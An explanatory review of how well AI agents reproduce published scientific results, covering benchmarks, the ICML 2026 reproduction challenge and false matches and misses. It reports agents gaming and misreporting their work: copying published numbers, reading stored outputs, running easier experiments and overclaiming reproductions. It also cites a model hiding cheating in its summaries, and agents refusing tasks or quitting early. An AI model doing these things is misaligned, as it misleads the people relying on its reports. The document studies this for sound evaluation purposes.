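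The bias matters because the Gaia space telescope measures distance by parallax, the tiny shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. A star 8 kiloparsecs away, roughly the distance to the centre of the galaxy, has a parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds. Rix and colleagues give a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds, which raises the parallax to 0.145 and reduces the calculated distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs. The agents had read this correction in the paper but didn't connect it with the later calculation until the twelve results showed how much it mattered. An experienced astronomer might well have made the connection at once.

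Six of the twelve analyses applied the correction, but only one of those six recovered the published value, so Wang and colleagues overstate its role when they call it the decisive information. The choice of stars and the part of the sky also mattered. In their first attempt, the selection rules stated in the paper produced nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis used 18,000 to 20,000, so the analysis that gave 2.70 may not have used the same stars as the original.

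An agent that picked one of the twelve analyses at random would miss the published value eleven times out of twelve, even with no bugs in its code. Such a miss is weak evidence against the paper. It would be more accurate to report that the published value lies within the range that defensible analyses produce, and that the range is half as wide as the value itself. This would also show readers how much the estimate depends on choices that the original paper didn't discuss.

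Matches are no more reliable as evidence. Twelve results spread evenly between 2.16 and 3.53 would be about 0.12 apart, so any number in that range, right or wrong, would be within about 0.06 of one of them. An agent that tried all twelve and reported the closest could almost always claim a match to within 3%.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out. They fixed the twelve analyses in advance, withheld the published value from the models while they generated the analyses, and looked for a match only after all twelve had finished. However, the people who designed the test already knew the value from their first attempt, so they weren't blind to it when they chose which options were reasonable. The paper still has placeholders for the model names, random seeds and number of runs, which makes the study hard to repeat.

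The problem is probably common, at least in astronomy. Wang and colleagues also examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that eleven left open at least one choice that an agent would need to make to reach the published number. However, one open choice was enough to count a paper, and some of the listed gaps may come from garbled text or missing supplements rather than from the papers themselves.

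### How false matches arise

The crudest false match comes from copying the published number. An agent whose training run has crashed can write the expected accuracy into its results file, or write a program that prints it. Hiding the target value, as Falck and colleagues did, makes this harder, but the number may still appear in the model's training data, on a website or in a later paper's comparison table. PaperBench leaves the published numbers visible and reruns the agent's script on a clean machine, so a results file the agent wrote directly doesn't count. A program that prints a copied number would still work after the rerun. The judge could miss it when grading result items, because for those it is given the script, its log and its output files but not the rest of the source code.

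An agent can also take its answer from a stored output. Authors often release logs, saved predictions or trained weights with their code, and an agent that lacks the compute to train the model may calculate the accuracy from the saved predictions. The result is real, but it comes from the authors' run, so the agent has checked their calculation without repeating their experiment. Whoever sets up a re-run can prevent this by deleting the stored outputs first. PaperBench's judge considers only result files that changed after the clean run began. PaperBench also bars agents from using the authors' repository. A text search of the agents' logs, followed by a manual check of the matches, found 10 violations in 646 runs. The search could find only the addresses on its list, so the true number may be higher.

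Tracing each number back to the run that produced it, as Hans and Bilionis require, is a more general protection against copied and stored numbers. The tracing is more convincing when the agent doesn't do it itself. In *RECLAIM*, a separate auditor confirmed less than the agents had claimed.

Tracing won't catch an agent that tunes its settings until its result matches the published one, because the final number does come from a real run. The record of earlier runs can reveal the tuning, so the agent should fix its options before it starts, keep every failed attempt, and report all its results, not just the best one. Hiding the published result from the agent also helps. However, programmers often discover a bug because a result is far from what they expected, and an agent that can't see the published result loses that clue. Hiding it may therefore prevent false matches but cause more false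 misses.

The hardest false match to catch is probably one where the agent runs an easier experiment than the paper's. The experiment is real, the number is new, and every record is in order. This happened in the Voyager replication with the hand-written skill library. A short running time can be a warning sign. Replicating a PaperBench paper takes an expert at least several days, yet the scripts that agents submitted finished in 5.5 minutes on average. Many of those scripts were broken or incomplete, but a five-minute run is unlikely to have repeated a long training experiment. To catch a substitution, a judge has to read the code and compare the data, model size, length of training and rival methods with those in the paper. PaperBench's judge agreed least with people when it had to assess code.

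The agent's own summary is not reliable evidence that a run matched the published result. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave the model an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. In a related test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked GPT-5.6 Sol for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks. According to OpenAI's system card for that model, it often played down its cheating or left it out of its summaries, while describing it as cheating in its private reasoning.

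Both tests were built to tempt the model, so their rates don't carry over to ordinary replications. But an agent that has to match a wrong result, or a correct one that it lacks the computing power to reach, also faces a task it can't honestly complete. A judge would have a better chance of detecting cheating if it could read the code, the logs and, where possible, the model's reasoning, because the final report alone wouldn't reveal it.

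### How false misses arise

A sound claim can look false because of chance, unstated choices, or an agent that stops too early. Starace and colleagues found that every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, treating the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. When they removed o1's option to stop and instructed it to work one step at a time, its average score on the same papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, so nearly half of the higher score depended on the agent's setup.

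A verdict of "failed" should therefore distinguish between an experiment that ran and gave a different answer, one that never ran properly, and one that the paper didn't describe well enough to repeat. Only the first counts against the claim, and then only if the agent ran enough seeds. One precaution that takes little extra work is to have the agent first reproduce a well-established result, such as the published score of the rival method. If it can't, its failure to reproduce the new method is probably stronger evidence of a problem with the agent than with the paper.

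## How often agents reproduce published results

Agents' measured success rates range from about one result in seven to nearly all results, depending on what the agent is given, which papers the test includes and what counts as success.

### With the authors' code and data

Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench in 2024 to test how well agents can rerun the code behind published papers. Its 90 papers cover computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit runnable code. In the hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to run the code and answer questions about the results.

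In 2024, the best agent solved only 19% of the hardest tasks in the benchmark CORE-Bench, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.5, running in the company's coding tool Claude Code, later did so well that the benchmark's maintainers announced *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard page for *Claude Code* lists this combination at 77.8%, but its accuracy rose close to the maximum after some grading errors were corrected by hand.

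Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the agents' logs for more problems. In the hardest set of 45 tasks, they found 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts that let an agent read the answer from a stored file without running the code. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in their corrected version, and several other agents missed only one. On a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two agents had perfect scores.

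These scores depend on both the model and the scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the output. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold in which Opus 4.6 scored 100%.

Agents are also poor at telling which of their own answers are right. When Nadgir and colleagues had five agents repeat the tasks and state their confidence, the agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a reader couldn't use it to decide which answers to check by hand.

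In a small randomised trial with 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, people who worked with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce results as people who worked alone. The real saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the solo sessions reached the three-hour limit unfinished, while all the assisted ones finished. The trial supports the claim that agents reduce human checking, but it didn't test whether they can replace it, because a person took part in every session.

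The packages in CORE-Bench are tidy, which makes them easier to re-run than research code often is. For SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues collected 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, many with code that needed repair. They removed titles and authors' names, blocked web searches, and wrote 221 tasks. Ten of the tasks are impossible because data or code are missing. For the rest, they kept only results that came out the same when people ran the code three times.

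They tested two agents three times each:

| Agent | Tasks answered correctly | Papers with every task correct | Tasks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

Codex often got stuck on missing software packages or on file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Claude Code got past these problems every time.

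The same two agents had perfect scores on CORE-Bench's 28 social-science papers when the titles and names were visible. With those removed, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% of tasks and Codex's to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had been retrieving some answers instead of computing them. That may be right, but Codex, which had always given an answer before, now gave none on 16.7% of tasks, so removing the names may have made the packages harder to run.

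The results on the ten impossible tasks are more worrying. The correct response is to report that the analysis can't be done, and both agents always did so when they had only the code and data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code was right only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%. When the agents were wrong, they tended to return the number printed in the paper, which is a false match. Claude Code, which was better at reproducing results, produced more of these false matches.

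In another test, the agents were free to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and had to select the results closest to the paper's. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell further, to 60.0%, while Claude Code's was 70.0%. Claude Code's accuracy had already fallen from 100% to 63.3% when it was given the paper without this instruction, so the instruction did not visibly lower it further. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless attribute the difference between 100% and 70.0% to the instruction. All these percentages come from ten tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

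### With whatever the authors released

CORE-Bench and SocSci-Repro-Bench leave out papers whose code people couldn't get to work, so neither shows how an agent would do on an ordinary paper. *RECLAIM* comes closer. Salunkhe and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, used a language model to work out what each had released, and checked the shortlisted papers by hand. They then chose 100 papers in three tiers:

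- Run (34 papers): the authors released code, data and trained model weights.
- Retrain (33 papers): the authors released code and data but no weights, so the agent has to train the model.
- Reimplement (33 papers): the authors released no code, so the agent has to write it. The data are public.

Before any agent started, the researchers set one target result, a tolerance and a computing budget for each paper. The target came from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. They excluded targets that needed more than 96 H100-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia H100 processor) and papers that depended on paid AI services.

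Four agents each tried to reproduce every paper once: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then traced each reported number to the run that produced it and gave the attempt a score from 0 to 10. Copying a number from the paper reduced the score to zero. An attempt counted as a reproduction if it scored at least 8.

The judge confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts, or 18%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rate in the Run tier, at 41%, and in the Retrain tier, at 27%. Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest rate in the Reimplement tier, at 15%, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

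These tiers are roughly equal in size, but the conference's papers aren't evenly spread across them. Of the 687 papers that the language model could fully classify, 33% belonged in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. Weighted by those shares, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall rate would be about 30%. This is only a rough estimate for the conference, because the benchmark excludes expensive experiments and each tier is small. A rate of 41% on 34 papers is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 58%.

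The rate in the Run tier is surprisingly low, perhaps partly because Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the code, data and weights were available, but not that running them produced the published result. The agents also had to choose the right experiment and install old software on unfamiliar machines. In five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight build failures in this tier, a package had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors.

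A language model also sorted the attempts by their main outcome:

| Main outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the target result | 72 |
| Ran a faithful experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| Wrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file, such as a different set of weights | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
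| Could not build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(The first row has 72 attempts, not 73, because the model filed one confirmed reproduction under "wrong released file".)

In 63 attempts, the agent made the avoidable mistake of not checking its own code. The more successful attempts in the Reimplement tier tested a rebuilt component against a number in the paper before using computing time on it. Agents ran the paper's main script as released in 58 of the 73 confirmed reproductions, but in only 160 of the 299 labelled failures.

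Lack of computing power explains few of the failures. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average. On the twelve papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6.2% of the budget and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. They mostly gave up or finished early.

The agents' own verdicts were unreliable in both directions. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the judge found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the judge confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and the judge confirmed 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash therefore hadn't claimed at least eight of its confirmed reproductions, so at most 65 of the 128 claims, or about half, were right.

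The judge makes mistakes too. Three people graded the 396 attempts that had started, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's verdicts had an F1 of 0.82 against their grades. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, the graders rejected about 13 of the 73 attempts the judge counted as reproductions and accepted about 13 that it rejected. Only one person graded each attempt, so we don't know how often two people would have disagreed.

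In *RECLAIM*, nobody repeated the papers' experiments by hand on the same machines, so when one of the 76 faithful attempts missed the tolerance, the cause could be the agent, the random seed, the hardware or a wrong number in the paper. Each agent had only one attempt per paper, so small differences between agents may be luck. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the rates are probably lower than the best agents of late 2026 could achieve.

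### Without the authors' code

Agents re-implementing the 48 economics and political-science papers from Kohler and colleagues did better than the agents in *RECLAIM*. People had already re-run all 48 papers successfully. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agents then had to fill in the tables using only this description and the data. In earlier trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.

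The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, produced coefficients with the same sign as the original 91% of the time, compared with 75% for the worst agent. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. The agents' rates exclude coefficients they didn't produce, and GPT-5.4 left out 14% of them. If missing coefficients count as failures, its rate falls to about 78%.

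More than 80% of the coefficients that GPT-5.4 did produce were within 1.96 of the original standard errors from the published values. This tolerance is generous because the agent uses the original data, so there is no new sampling error to allow for. If a published coefficient is 1.5 standard errors above zero, a result of zero counts as close enough.

The results look weaker when Kohler and colleagues grade whole papers. They grade each number by its percentage error, with an A for deviations up to 2% and a B for deviations up to 20%, then average the grades for each paper. At best, an agent earned an A on about a fifth of the papers and an A or B on 63%.

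Repeated runs also disagreed. When two agents attempted 20 papers three times, a coefficient moved by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs. Table grades were steadier, with more than 80% of tables staying within one grade. A single run therefore gives a fair picture of how well an agent does on a paper, but is weak evidence about any particular coefficient.

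A language model traced the causes of these agents' errors, but human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 explanations they checked. It is therefore uncertain how many of the errors came from incomplete descriptions in the papers.

Salunkhe and colleagues describe AutoExperiment as a benchmark that removes up to five functions from the working code of four papers to test how success changes as the agent has to write more of the code. Four papers are too few to draw many conclusions from about a whole field. On ReplicationBench, which covers astrophysics, the best models scored below 20% in 2025, but newer models have since replaced them.

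The most recent evidence on frontier models comes from simulations in physics, chemistry, biology and robotics. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 93 papers, each with a task description and the specialist software it needed, but not the authors' code. The benchmark comes from the company UniPat AI and is separate from OpenAI's PaperBench. Agents had 4 to 72 hours per task. The evaluators then deleted the agents' outputs, reran the submitted programs and graded only the new results. A paper counted as fully reproduced if the agent scored more than 90% on a hidden rubric.

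GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers (14%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully reproduced 12. For 71 of the papers, no agent did so. Average rubric scores were much higher, at 59% for Astra and 58% for Fable 5.1, so the agents usually completed a good part of the work. Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks, and its result for those includes work by Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

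The agents were weakest at showing that their results supported the paper's claim. They averaged 43% on this stage, compared with 63% on setting up the scientific model and 62% on running it. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both setting up and running the experiment, only 53 fully reproduced the paper. In one case, Astra simulated a component that connects an optical fibre to a chip and got full marks for running the simulation, but only 41.9% for validating the result.

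Scores varied widely between fields, averaging 84% in computational materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters. The benchmark shares some of *RECLAIM*'s weaknesses. For example, each agent attempted each paper only once, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of the strongest agent in *RECLAIM*, fully reproduced seven papers, compared with 13 for Astra. This gap is another reason to expect that frontier models would do better on *RECLAIM* than the agents it tested.

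### With new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses reports by human replicators who tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences on data that the original studies hadn't used. The reports come from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran with the non-profit Center for Open Science. Of the benchmark's 39 claims, 20 replicated and 19 did not, according to the paper. A claim counted as replicated if the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

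The agent first extracts the claim and methods from the paper and searches the web for suitable new data. It then writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim holds. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the replicators' data for the later steps so that a failed search would not affect them. In the main test they also supplied existing analysis code, which the agent translated into Python.

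GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human replicators on 76.9% of the 39 claims, o3 on 66.7%, GPT-4o on 61.5% and GPT-5-mini on 48.7%. If 20 of the claims replicated, an agent that always answered "it replicates" would have scored 51%, slightly more than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 agreed with the replicators less often when it had the data but had to write its own code.

None of these agents could have completed a full replication alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested web searches on 19 claims, and GPT-5 found at least one of the required data sources for 63% of them and all of the sources for only 16%. The search test also covers only claims that can be checked with archived or online data. Many claims in psychology require a new experiment with human participants, and an agent would need people to run it.

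### Why the rates don't fit on one scale

The main results are hard to compare even when the agents receive similar materials:

| Test | The agent receives | Success means | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues | Code and data | Correct answers about the code's output | 100% of 39 tasks |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues | Code and data | Every task for the paper is correct | 78% of 54 papers |
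| *RECLAIM*, Run tier, Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code, data and weights | One target result is within tolerance | 41% of 34 papers |
| *RECLAIM*, Reimplement tier | Paper and data | One target result is within tolerance | 15% of 33 papers |
| Economics and political science, Kohler and colleagues | Methods description and data | A coefficient has the right sign | 91% of coefficients produced |
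| PaperBenchX, Wu and colleagues | Paper, task description and software | More than 90% on a rubric | 14% of 93 papers |
| ReplicatorBench, Nguyen and colleagues | Paper, new data and analysis code | Same verdict as human replicators | 77% of 39 claims |

An agent on ReplicatorBench chooses between two verdicts and can be right by luck about half the time, while an agent on *RECLAIM* has to produce a particular number from a real experiment, which it can hardly do by luck. The table therefore doesn't show that replication with new data is easier than re-implementation.

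The reproduction rate depends as much on the choice of papers as on the materials the agent receives. GPT-5.3-Codex, running in Codex, solved 97.4% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks but only 62.1% of those in SocSci-Repro-Bench, although it had code and data in both. The definition of success can also change the rate for a single set of runs. In *RECLAIM*'s Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27% of the target results but at least partly reproduced 67% of the papers.

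A fair comparison would test the same agent on the same papers several times, with less material each time and one definition of success. AutoExperiment does something similar with its four papers. *RECLAIM* applies one definition to all its tiers, but each tier contains different papers, and papers without released code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons.

### How often agents reject false claims

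An agent that replaces a human checker has to reproduce right claims and reject wrong ones. Most benchmarks can't measure the second ability. CORE-Bench, SocSci-Repro-Bench and the test by Kohler and colleagues use results that people had already reproduced, and experts had a working version of every PaperBenchX experiment. *RECLAIM* may include some wrong results, but nobody knows which.

How far a reader can trust an agent's approval depends on three quantities. Suppose that a share f of all claims is false, that the agent rejects a share r of the false claims, and that it accepts a share a of the sound ones. The share of accepted claims that are false is then:

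f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)a]

An agent's reproduction rate on sound papers estimates a, the share of sound papers it approves, but not r, the share of unsound papers it rejects. An agent that approved everything would have a perfect a and an r of zero.

ReplicatorBench is the only test of the seven in the table that includes claims known to have failed replication. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes this as deliberate, so that agents have to recognise when a result doesn't hold. But the main results average the agents' performance over claims that replicated and claims that failed, and give no separate rate for the ones that failed.

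GPT-5's average accuracy, precision, recall and F1 can't all be right if 20 claims replicated and 19 didn't. They fit exactly if GPT-5 was right about 14 of 21 claims in one group and 16 of 18 in the other. Either group could be the one that failed to replicate, so GPT-5 rejected either 89% or 67% of the failed claims. The higher figure is perhaps more likely, because it requires only one claim to have changed groups.

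The difference matters in practice. If 20% of claims were false, the formula would give these results:

| | Rejects 89% of false claims, accepts 67% of sound ones | Rejects 67% of false claims, accepts 89% of sound ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that are false | 4% | 9% |
| Rejected claims that are sound | 60% | 40% |

In both cases, the agent's approval would raise confidence in a claim well above the initial 80%. But a rejection would be wrong so often that a person would have to check it. The numbers are also very uncertain, since 16 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate between about 67% and 97%. And a claim that failed one human replication isn't necessarily false, because the replication may have missed a real effect.

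Other tests provide less direct evidence. REPRO-Bench asks agents to rate 112 social-science papers on a four-level scale from irreproducible to fully reproducible, and Alizadeh and colleagues report a best accuracy of 36.6%. That figure doesn't distinguish between accepting bad papers and rejecting good ones. The ten impossible tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench test whether an agent reports that materials are missing, which is easier than discovering that a complete analysis is wrong. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, SPOT asks agents to find real errors in published papers but not to replicate the experiments.

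The newest model Nguyen and colleagues tested was GPT-5, and the 2026 tests of stronger agents contain few or no claims known to be false. ReplicatorBench is now part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs different agents under the same conditions, so results for newer models may follow. Those results would be more useful if the claims that failed replication were reported separately.

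## What happened when agents re-ran whole conferences

Unlike the papers in many benchmarks, most papers accepted at a conference have never been re-run, so some of their results are probably wrong. In the summer of 2026, agents tried to reproduce more than two thousand papers from one large machine-learning conference. Two other conferences used agents that year to check the code behind their papers.

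### The ICML 2026 challenge

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, organised the largest effort with AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. The challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August and offered $4,000 in computing credits as prizes (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). The aim was to reproduce the main claims of every paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which accepted 6,352 papers (Xu, *ICML 2026 Review*, 2026).

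An entrant picked a paper and gave it to a coding agent. Under Hugging Face's guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the agent had to attempt papers even if their code hadn't been released, so the challenge mixed re-running with re-implementation. For each claim that an experiment could test, the agent had to run at least one substantial experiment, if feasible, and record the command, hardware, result and how the scale compared with the paper's. If it could manage only a much smaller experiment or had to use synthetic data, it had to label the result "toy" and explain what had stopped it from doing more. Replacing the paper's language model with a similar open one didn't make a result "toy", provided the original model wasn't the paper's own contribution.

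The agent published its work as a logbook, a public record with a page for each claim. An LLM judge then read the logbook and marked each claim as verified, falsified, toy or inconclusive. A commenter beneath a Hugging Face post by ProCreations, the entrant in second place, worked out the scoring from the leaderboard's data. A verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy result earned one, and an inconclusive result earned nothing. These values give exactly the totals of the top two entrants:

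| Entrant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 |

A falsification earned as much as a verification, so entrants had no reason to favour agreeing with the paper. But admitting that a test was inconclusive earned nothing, which gave them a reason to push for a definite answer. They could also gain more by covering many papers than by studying one carefully. Each of the top two entrants published about 19 logbooks a day, covering around 100 claims. Nobody can examine 100 experiments a day, so the agents and the judge must have done nearly all the checking for these two entrants.

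As a precaution, the organisers planned to read the logbooks of likely winners before awarding prizes, but most logbooks weren't contenders. They also set aside $500 for the best negative result and $500 for the best reproduction in which a person took an active part.

### What the entrants reported

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the organisers' account of the challenge, reports that 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers, or about 35% of the conference's papers.

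| Outcome | Papers | Share of papers attempted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Paper fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Different teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

Results for many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because the authors hadn't released what the agents needed, or because the agents had run only small-scale tests.

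The 51% and the 23% are hard to interpret because a paper needed only one such verdict to count. Each paper had about three logbooks on average, and the leading entrants' logbooks covered five or six claims each, which suggests roughly 16 verdicts per paper. If none of the papers contained a mistake, but the agents and judge wrongly falsified 1.6% of sound claims, and those errors were independent, about 23% of papers would still have at least one falsified claim. Real errors would not be spread so evenly, and some of the falsifications were correct, but the 23% can't serve as an estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong.

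The errors that people later confirmed are more informative. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, counterexamples that appear too late in a run for short experiments to catch, and a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that differed between a paper's theory and its code. In another case, padding tokens, which are added to make texts equal in length, had distorted an evaluation. The organisers contacted authors, some of whom confirmed the findings and began correcting their papers. A plain re-run would probably have missed at least the loss-function error.

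Some falsifications turned out to be wrong. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe one that the organisers withdrew after finding that the replicator had compared runtimes in different units. A careful reader could catch that mistake quickly, but someone has to check each falsification, and with claims under dispute in about 510 papers, most probably still depend only on an agent and an LLM judge. Abid himself concludes that people need to oversee this kind of replication, particularly to spot flawed assumptions and interpret how a system behaves over long runs.

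### One corollary, two verdicts

The commenter also looked for claims on which agents had disagreed, and found 405 that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. These claims came from 240 papers, close to Abid's count of 242. Of ProCreations's 267 falsified claims, 142 were marked as verified in somebody else's logbook. The same language model, GLM-5.2, had judged all of them.

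The commenter's main example comes from *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026). A learning rate sets how far each training step changes a network's weights, and different layers can have different rates. Pang and colleagues study small linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. They ask whether two layers should have equal learning rates if the total is fixed. They conclude that unequal rates do better after one training step, but that equal rates become locally optimal after two steps if the network is wide enough, meaning that making the rates slightly unequal would increase the error on test data.

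The total learning rate is η₁ + η₂ = 2h^α, where h is the network's width and α controls how quickly the rates grow with width. According to the commenter, Corollary 5.6 of the paper covers α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 different widths and found that equal rates were locally the worst choice, so the judge marked the claim as falsified. Another entrant, AceVikings, tested α at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths, and the judge marked the claim as verified. AceVikings had also seen the claim fail at α = 0.66, but attributed this to the result needing very wide networks near the boundary.

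A short calculation shows which of them was right. The comment doesn't say which of the paper's networks the corollary covers, but a limit of 2/3 fits the three-layer one, in which only the first two layers are trained. After two steps, this network produces the correct answer multiplied by a factor g, plus an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Leaving out the smaller terms, the factor is:

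g = (2(η₁ + η₂)/h) × (1 + η₁η₂/h)

A perfect network would have g = 1. For a fixed total η₁ + η₂, the product η₁η₂ is largest when the two rates are equal, so equal rates give the largest possible g. This brings the network closer to the right answer while g is below 1, but once g is above 1, it makes the overshoot as large as possible.

With equal rates, each rate is h^α and the formula becomes:

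g = 4h^(α−1) × (1 + h^(2α−1))

At α = 0.5, this is 8/√h, which drops below 1 once the width exceeds 64, so equal rates are best in any reasonably wide network. At α = 2/3, g approaches 4 as the network gets wider, so the network overshoots about fourfold and more width doesn't help. At α = 0.66, g is roughly 4h^(−0.02), which drops below 1 only when the width exceeds 10³⁰.

Both agents' experiments were sound. The corollary fails at the endpoint, as ProCreations's agent found. AceVikings was right that the failure at 0.66 comes from slow convergence, although nobody could build a network wide enough to see the claim hold there. If the corollary does include the endpoint, Pang and colleagues could correct it by changing "at most 2/3" to "less than 2/3", a detail missing from a verdict of "verified" or "falsified".

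The judge graded each logbook on the evidence it contained, so its verdicts describe the logbooks, as the commenter points out, and don't settle whether the paper is right. To settle that, someone has to compare the logbooks and work out why they differ. The disagreement was discovered only because two entrants happened to test the same claim. If only AceVikings had tested it, the corollary would have been listed as verified.

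### A speed claim tested with mathematics problems

Other logbooks contain no test of the paper. PipeSD is a method for running language models faster by splitting the work between a local device and the cloud. A small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. The PipeSD paper claims average speed-ups of 1.16 to 2.16 times over three existing methods and, in one scenario, cloud energy savings of 14.3% to 25.3%.

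To test these claims, JIghomena (*ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*) gave ten mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model unrelated to PipeSD. The model attempted each problem twice and got 70% right. The experiment didn't run PipeSD or measure speed or energy use. Four of the paper's six claims are nevertheless labelled as toy reproductions in the logbook. One is that PipeSD saves energy, and the evidence given is the number of words in the model's answers. Another is that PipeSD stays faster at different network speeds, and the mathematics results are described as "directionally consistent with the paper's claim".

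JIghomena marked the other two claims as inconclusive in the logbook because testing them would supposedly require reinforcement learning. That reason is wrong, since one claim is about scheduling and the other is a measured speed-up. It may have come from a template, as JIghomena also used a ten-problem test on a paper about models that process long texts.

The entrant chose these labels, which are worth four points by the logbook's estimate. Under the challenge's rules, "toy" means a smaller or narrower version of the paper's experiment, so all six claims should have been labeled inconclusive and earned nothing. A person who opened the logbook would notice the problem within a minute, while someone who saw only a table of verdicts would take the results for weak but genuine evidence about PipeSD.

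### SAI Labs and the 168 oral papers

SAI Labs, co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, ran a more uniform test on the same conference. It used one system on all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments where they could, and compared the results with the published ones.

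The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 cases and more than 80% in only eight. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The eight papers are 7.6% of 105 and 8.7% of 92, so the choice of total makes little difference.

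How the score treats claims that the agents couldn't test matters much more. The median paper scored between 28% and 30%. When SAI left out experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more powerful hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Untested claims therefore explain a good part of the low scores. Mistakes by the agents, which were common in *RECLAIM*, probably explain some of the rest, but SAI's scores don't separate them from mistakes in the papers.

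The study's scores can't show that papers at top conferences contain too much exaggeration and fabrication, although 机器之心 presents the study as support for an OpenAI researcher's complaint that they do. Broken software, missing files and incomplete instructions all lower a paper's score, but none of them means the authors invented anything. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can now repeat those experiments exactly, even if the original work was honest.

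Two individual findings are stronger evidence of a problem than the scores are. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither that model nor a script to calculate the scores. Anyone can confirm findings like these by opening the files, without repeating a long training run.

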